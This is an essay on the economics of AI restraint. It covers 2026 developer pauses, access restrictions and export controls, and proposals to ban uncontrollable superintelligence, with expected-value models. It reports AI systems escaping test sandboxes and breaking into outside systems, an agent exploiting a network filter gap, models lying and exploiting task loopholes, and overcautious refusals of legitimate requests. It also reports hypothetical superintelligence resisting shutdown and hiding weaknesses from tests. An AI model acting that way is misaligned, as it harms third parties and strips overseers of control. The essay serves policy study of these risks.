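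The restriction lasted about nine weeks. On 2 June Anthropic gave roughly 150 more organisations access to Claude Mythos (LeoDex, *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but more safety filters, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

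Anthropic's missed sales can only be estimated roughly. In May the company put its sales at $47 billion a year, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If an immediate general release would have raised that by a tenth, the nine-week wait cost about $800 million, or less than 2% of a year's sales. Anthropic also gave away $100 million in access credits.

The restriction also had commercial benefits. Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, told Fortune (2026) that it was "pretty great brand-building" and would impress the security chiefs of large companies, who are potential customers. OpenAI was preparing to restrict a similar model in the same way, so Anthropic ran little risk of losing those customers to its closest rival.

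Customers then complained that the new models refused too many legitimate requests. In September Anthropic released versions that interrupted medical and biological questions 85% less often and, for some users, cybersecurity work about 60% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Some of that change may reflect more accurate filters rather than weaker ones, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to make it, since the company was about to sell shares to the public.

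### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would slow the model's development, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

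By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this meant that the model, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later, less than four weeks after announcing the delay, and reserved the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. The evidence of danger had grown during the delay, but OpenAI still put the model on sale, with more safeguards.

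The second pause began after a research agent exploited a gap in the filtering of its network traffic on 20 September and reached a public chatbot on the internet, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and decided to abandon the training run involved, but kept ChatGPT and its other public services running. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

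OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout the pauses, so they slowed its research and delayed a launch rather than reducing its current income. The company described the "great cost and delays" of its new security rules but gave no figure. The delay to Astra probably lost it some sales. After the launch, demand strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

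Monitoring may cost more than the pauses in the long run because the expense recurs, whereas a pause might last only two weeks. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it.

### Removed abilities and unreleased models

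The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some of a model's hacking ability instead of delaying the model. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The commercial loss was probably small, because most customers want a model for other work. The safety gain may not last, because Moonshot published the model's weights in November, and anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in.

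Other models never reach customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, although its staff used it "heavily" for coding and for generating data. Anthropic called this standard research practice. A developer that keeps a model private still earns something from it if the model helps to build the next product.

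By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources described internal models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some staff wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

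If companies kept their strongest models internal, they would give up some income without removing the main danger. OpenAI was still testing or training its models, and had not yet sold them, when they broke into Hugging Face and later reached the internet. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Stopping training would address the danger more directly, but neither company has agreed to do that indefinitely. The closest Anthropic has come is a disclosed delay of at least six weeks to its next model.

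### Export controls

Governments have accepted larger losses than the companies have, though mostly for a different purpose. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the ban to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limits. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. When the United States restricted that one too, in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. Those lost sales equal roughly 0.1% of US quarterly output. The national loss was smaller because Nvidia could redirect some of its manufacturing capacity to chips for other buyers.

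The government soon reversed part of the ban in return for a share of the export income that the United States had given up for security reasons. In the summer of 2025 it agreed to allow H20 sales for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25%. Even the original ban was a poor example of restraint over dangerous AI, because its purpose was to slow a rival and American developers could buy as many of the chips as they liked.

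On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by shutting both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind and noted that Anthropic's older models remained on sale.

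The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. At the rate Anthropic gave in May, its total sales over nineteen days would have been about $2.4 billion. The actual loss must have been far lower, because the two models had been on sale for only three days before the order and customers could return to the older ones. Investors worried more about what might happen next. Fortune (2026) asked whether Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion accounted for the risk of the government shutting off its main product overnight. Anthropic promised to let federal officials test future frontier models before release.

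### Voluntary promises, bills and local votes

The government has been less willing to restrain the industry as a whole. In late September 2026, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later, he and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

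*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors cost very little compared with the sales of Google or OpenAI. The accord could matter more if an audit led a company to withdraw a product, but none of the dated commitments requires this.

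Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that go further than the accord, though none is law. Unlike the accord, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would grant that power without setting binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It comes closest to giving up a large gain, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and limiting the speed of progress would still allow dangerous systems to be built eventually.

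American voters have been more willing than Congress to reject AI investment. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). These communities may lose construction work and tax revenue. But Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) attributes their opposition to electricity bills, water use and air pollution, not fear of uncontrollable systems. They gave up little of AI's wider benefit, since companies can build elsewhere and residents can still use the services. The votes fit the earlier pattern in which people give up a profitable technology more easily when most of the profit goes to others.

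### Protecting revenue or fearing loss of control?

Even a company interested only in income would have had good reasons to take most of these precautions. A model that attacks a stranger's computers can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and government orders, which can arrive abruptly, as Anthropic found in June. Precautions can also help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. The restrictions were short, and companies eased several of them once they had safeguards or faced complaints.

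Still, a desire to avoid scandal does not easily explain everything OpenAI did. It stopped research that customers never see, and kept its largest run on hold after the two-week pause ended. It also acted days after Anthropic said that Anthropic's own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Models of the race suggest that restraint is hardest to sustain when one developer holds back alone, though two weeks were unlikely to decide who won. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who said that researchers inside the companies had "a lot of real concern".

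Fear of losing control probably influenced these decisions, but too little money was at stake to show how much income that fear could outweigh. The companies could afford to wait because their existing products kept earning money. The economic objection is about much larger losses, such as those from a permanent ban on more advanced systems. Testing that objection would require a costlier choice, such as a developer holding back a model for years while rivals sold something similar.

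Both leading developers suggest they would do more if others were bound too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to "shift incentives" so that safety can keep up. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Mowshowitz reads the same prospectus as playing down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and as ruling out most forms of slowing down unless the whole industry joins. A month later, Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The powerful models that both companies have yet to release will test that promise more than a delay of a few weeks.

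## Would a ban on uncontrollable systems alone escape the economic objection?

Several groups want governments to go further than the brief pauses of 2026 and ban systems that nobody could control, while letting most of the AI industry continue. They argue that such a system would be worthless to whoever built it. If that is right, states would lose nothing by banning it, and the cases of states giving up weapons would again be fair precedents.

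### Where the proposals draw the line

The shortest proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, is a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released the statement on 22 October 2025. By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatories, including eight Nobel laureates and political figures as far apart as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and Britain now propose a similar ban.

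Requiring public support makes the ban broader than one on uncontrollable systems alone. If scientists agreed that people could control a superintelligence but the public still opposed it, countries would have to go without a system that worked.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, would set the limit at a lower level of capability. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy (acting without a person's direction), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. A system that answers questions on any subject but takes no action is general and intelligent but not autonomous. Under his proposal, companies could keep building both, but not systems that match top human experts on all three properties, which rules out human-level general AI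 as well as superintelligence.

Aguirre would enforce this partly by capping computation. No AI system could run faster than 10^20 operations (single steps of arithmetic) a second, or use more than 10^27 in total, which was more than anyone had used to train a model as of March 2025. Aguirre doubts that such a cap would stop every dangerous system below superintelligence, so he would also make developers of systems that combined all three properties liable for any harm, even if they had taken care.

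*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a limit a thousand times lower. Countries would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance. Anyone who owns more than 16 top-end AI chips would have to keep them in monitored buildings. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

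By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 operations. People could still use those models and make small changes to them, but nobody could build larger successors. An international body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Finke examines how countries would decide to relax such a limit. None of the eight treaties in Finke's survey, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. Finke grades possible conditions on four criteria. The most important is how accurately they track the danger, followed by how much freedom they leave each country, how easily countries can verify them, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but AI may be just as dangerous on that date. Progress in safety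 research tracks the danger better but leaves more room for argument.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit and a new organisation that would use the time to work out proper conditions. If countries could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could leave sooner, on four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances such as an outsider catching up. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a data centre for frontier AI.

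### Why an uncontrollable system might be worth nothing

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that no state has an interest in anyone developing "a technology that no one can control". A nuclear weapon is a tool that people use, whereas a superintelligence could copy and improve itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, calls this "the ultimate principal-agent problem", the problem of getting an agent to serve the person it is supposed to work for. Aguirre compares a human in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's rules might require everyone to do what the fern wants, but the fern could not understand what they were doing, let alone correct them.

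An AI system benefits its owner only if it does something the owner or a customer wants. Nobody can count on an uncontrollable system to do that, so a state that gives one up loses no benefit it could have relied on. The closest precedent is germ warfare, which the United States gave up without payment after Nixon's advisers doubted its value.

But a system can be beneficial without being dependable. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. Customers still pay billions for them. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests judging AI by the benefits that remain after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. The remainder is probably positive for today's models, because most of their failures have been small, but it could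 easily be negative for a system that could kill everyone in a single failure. So the argument holds for systems that are both uncontrollable and extremely powerful, which are the ones the campaigners have in mind.

It also influences only governments that accept its premise. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody is close to being able to use superintelligence for their own benefit, so a country that understood this would have no reason to cheat on a ban. The supplement concedes that some country might be reckless enough to build superintelligence if doing so had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, think the real odds are far worse.

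Many experts are less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, and the other 62% put it lower. A government that agreed with the majority would therefore accept odds close to those Yudkowsky and Soares reject, and would not regard superintelligence as worthless.

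### Deciding before anyone knows

A government would have to decide about a system that might or might not turn out to be controllable. Suppose it could build a superintelligence now. If people can control the system, the country gains G = 2.8, measured in years of national output, which is Sytsma's higher valuation of having AI agents until 2045. If they cannot, the country loses L = 30, an invented figure. With q as the chance of control, the expected value of building at once is

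qG − (1 − q)L

This is positive only if q is above L / (G + L) = 30 / 32.8, or about 0.915. A government that put the chance of control at 90% would therefore expect to lose nothing by not building the system, even though the system would probably have made it rich.

The government could also wait for a test that shows whether people can control the system. Suppose waiting reduces the gain by a fifth. If the system passes, the country builds it and gains 2.24. If it fails, the country doesn't build it and loses nothing. The expected value of waiting is 2.24 times q.

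| Chance of control (q) | Build at once | Wait for proof |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −13.60 | 1.12 |
| 80% | −3.76 | 1.79 |
| 90% | −0.48 | 2.02 |
| 95% | 1.16 | 2.13 |
| 99% | 2.47 | 2.22 |

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a 95% chance of control might tempt someone. At those odds, building at once has a positive value, but waiting is worth nearly twice as much. Waiting gives up 0.56 if the system is controllable, or about 0.53 on average, but it removes a 5% chance of losing 30, which is worth 1.5. Building at once is better only if the government is more than 98% sure of control.

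A loss (L) of 30 years of output is probably too low. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, and Jones values a year of life at about six years of consumption. That comes to 240 years of consumption, or roughly 160 years of American output, before any discounting. With L at 160, building at once would require 98% confidence even if the only alternative were never building.

How long a country could wait before losing a fifth of the gain depends on how fast AI would make its economy grow. At the median growth rates in Sytsma's simulations, and with the same discount rate, a wait of about 20 months would lose a fifth of the gain to 2045. The five-year wait that Finke recommends would lose about half. At a 95% chance of control, waiting is better than building at once if it loses less than 56% of the gain, so five years would be just short enough. A wait of several decades, which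 the draft agreement allows for, would make sense only to a government that was less confident of control.

### If the test is imperfect or a rival does not wait

These results assume that the test works. If the chance of control is 95%, waiting for the test would be better than building at once even if the test caught only 36% of uncontrollable systems. If the chance is 50%, the test would have to catch about 93% of them, or the country would do better never to build. So the more dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is, the better the test it needs before relying on the result.

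A test could also be too strict. At 95%, waiting would be worth less than building immediately if the test wrongly failed more than about 45% of controllable systems.

Current tests are far from meeting this standard. Finke describes a test of whether people could trick an AI system into giving harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten of the developer's questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The people attacking the system in this misuse test were trying to expose its weaknesses, whereas a superintelligence that wanted to escape control would have a reason to hide its own.

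Finke discusses stricter kinds of proof. Researchers might extract a readable program from a neural network and prove mathematically that the program meets safety requirements, or list every concept the network uses and use those concepts to explain its answers. Many developers think provably safe AI is unachievable. If they are right, a ban that required such a proof could last indefinitely, and the country would give up the whole gain from a controllable system instead of a fifth of it.

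The example also assumes that rivals wait. Suppose instead that a rival might build the same system at once, with the same 5% chance of losing control. If it did, the country that waited would get none of the gain but would still suffer the catastrophe if the rival lost control, so waiting would be worth −1.5. If building at once were still worth 1.16, the country should wait only if it thought the chance of the rival going ahead was below about 27%. This agrees with the race models, in which a danger large enough to justify a joint pause is often too small to justify pausing alone.

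### Autonomy brings both the profit and the danger

The property that makes AI hard to control may also make it valuable. Aguirre says AI companies could earn a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human workers. To replace a worker, an AI system needs to handle varied tasks without constant supervision. Most of the extra growth in Sytsma's simulations came from systems of this kind, not from tools. Miotti complains that the leading companies are making their systems as autonomous as possible, and profit is an obvious reason to do so.

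A ban that named dangerous abilities would have the same difficulty. Finke suggests that countries might one day restrict systems that can copy themselves, carry out cyberattacks on their own, or perform "a large fraction of cognitive labor" without help. Countries could probably give up the first two abilities without losing much economic value, but investors have paid for the third. Finke acknowledges that countries might disagree about which abilities are valuable enough to leave unrestricted.

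Aguirre replies that people can get "(almost) everything" they want from AI tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained anything bigger. But Webb assumed that companies could keep refining models of that size, and the draft agreement would severely restrict this.

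Keeping people in charge might reduce output less than the comparison between tools and agents suggests. If every worker left their old job to supervise ten AI agents, each as productive as a person, labour would increase tenfold. In Sytsma's equation, output would then be about four and a half times as high, with no change in buildings or machines. Unsupervised agents would have a further advantage, because their number could keep growing while the number of people hardly grows. So a rule requiring human supervision could allow a very large increase in income but prevent much of the growth after that.

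However, the supervised agents in this example would be general and capable, and their owners would have a constant incentive to supervise them less. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A possible solution is to connect several limited components, none of them close to human-level general AI, so that people can follow what passes between them. This might take more engineering work than one large network, so companies may prefer the large network unless a limit on computation rules it out.

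Aguirre also accepts that curing diseases would take longer without human-level general AI, and calls this "a real cost". The defence is that almost everyone still gets the benefit if people wait until they can build the system safely, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. This is a good reply about income but a weaker one about medicine, because people who die during the wait never get the benefit.

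A ban on human-level general AI would therefore give up valuable systems that might be controllable, to lower the risk of building uncontrollable ones. Aguirre grants that people might be able to manage human-level systems if they stayed at that level, but he expects competition and the systems' ability to improve themselves to push them on to superintelligence.

### Limits on computation also catch harmless systems

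Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit computation instead because inspectors can measure it. The draft treaty would presume that anyone who exceeded the limit without permission was trying to build superintelligence, even if they were training a translation system.

The cost of this approach depends on where negotiators set the limit. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations was higher than the amount used to train any model that existed when he proposed it. The draft agreement's cap of 10^24 is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Almost any new general-purpose model that a leading company would want to sell today would probably exceed the draft's cap. The drafters chose a low figure because they do not know where the danger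 begins and expect better methods to make small training runs more powerful.

The draft also restricts research. Scientists could keep developing AI for specific purposes, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, but not better ways of training general-purpose systems or more efficient AI chips. At present, the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year. If the price of an operation stayed the same, a model that cost $81 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. Most of this saving would be lost under the draft, by design, so AI services would get cheaper much more slowly than under a ban on superintelligence alone.

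Exemptions and revisions could reduce the economic loss. The international body could allow larger training runs for medicine or self-driving cars, and the United States and China could agree to raise the limit. But a generous exemption would give companies a reason to present a general-purpose system as a medical one. The paper cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, since it capped the size of warships and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of them. Those ships earned no income, so the treaty doesn't show that countries would accept such a crude limit on a profitable industry.

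Leaving existing models in use protects most of what AI companies earn now. This exemption depends on the authors' judgement in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. They warn that once AI can do a substantial part of AI research, countries will have to control the use of models as well as their training. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a plan to build this kind of AI. If the plan succeeds, a later ban might have to restrict products that millions of customers already use, and would cost much more than the same ban in 2025.

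### Small steps and falling costs

An AI system slightly closer to the danger can be worth slightly more. A training run of 1.1 × 10^24 operations is hardly more dangerous than one of 10^24, so a company could always argue for a small exception. If regulators raised the limit by 10% every quarter, it would be nearly ten times as high after six years. The draft agreement guards against this by requiring American and Chinese consent to any lasting change in the limit. Finke's method allows increases in stages, but only when countries have met conditions agreed beforehand. Both would work better than case-by-case exceptions, but neither can remove the incentive to ask for a higher limit.

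Even an unchanged limit gets harder to enforce over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens after one developer demonstrates a dangerous ability. As hardware improves, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads, the ability becomes cheaper to reproduce. Each government, company or criminal group tries to acquire it once the cost falls below what it is worth to them. More of them therefore try over time, even if the ability's worth to each of them stays the same.

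Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to reproduce and the cost falls to a third each year, which is how fast the number of operations needed for training has recently fallen. The other figures here are invented. Ten organisations value the ability at $2 billion, a hundred at $50 million and a thousand at $5 million. At first, only the ten would pay for it. After three years the cost is $37 million, and 110 organisations would pay. After five years it is about $4 million, and whoever enforces the ban has to watch all 1,110.

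The same trend could undermine the draft agreement's allowance for small owners. An unmonitored group of 16 chips would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, which is slow enough to make cheating impractical. But if training methods kept improving threefold a year, after four years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about nine days. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, though they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Miotti also warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

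In Sytsma's framework, nobody acquires an ability that is worth less than nothing to them, however cheap it becomes. This answers the concern about falling costs only if every organisation that could build an uncontrollable system believes it is worth less than nothing. If each has an independent 1% chance of misjudging the danger and going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with ten organisations, 67% with 110, and close to 100% with 1,110.

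Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar measures delay the spread of a dangerous ability but may not contain it permanently, and that governments should use the delay to restrict whatever else a person would need to do harm with it. For a biological attack, that might include laboratory supplies. This is good advice for AI that people misuse, but it offers less protection against a superintelligence that could obtain what it needed on its own. Under a ban on uncontrollable systems, the time would be more useful for research on control, which would also eventually allow countries to lift the ban.

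### Which narrow ban escapes the objection?

A ban covering only systems that had failed a reliable test of control would escape the economic objection completely. States would forgo no economic gain by accepting it, so the precedents of states giving up weapons would be as relevant to it as to any other danger that has no value. No such test exists at present, so no government can write this ban into a treaty.

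A ban on superintelligence until there is proof of control escapes the economic objection only for a government that thinks control unlikely enough. If the gain is 2.8 years of national output and the loss is 30, that means a government that puts the chance of control below about 91.5%, because it would not want to build the system now even without a ban. A more confident government would be giving something up, but mainly the value lost to delay. In the example, a delay that loses a fifth of the gain would cost 0.56 years of national output. Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost about 1.1 years of national income in total, though spread over six decades, so a state has been willing to bear a cost of that size. The comparison holds only if the ban ends when the proof arrives. Finke's work matters because without a workable way to end the ban, the government would lose the technology's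 entire value.

Aguirre's limit on human-level general AI and the low computing limit in the draft agreement weaken the economic objection but do not remove it. Both would let companies keep earning money from existing models and many specialised systems, but they would also rule out systems that people could have controlled and would have paid for. Their supporters therefore have to argue that the extra safety is worth that loss.
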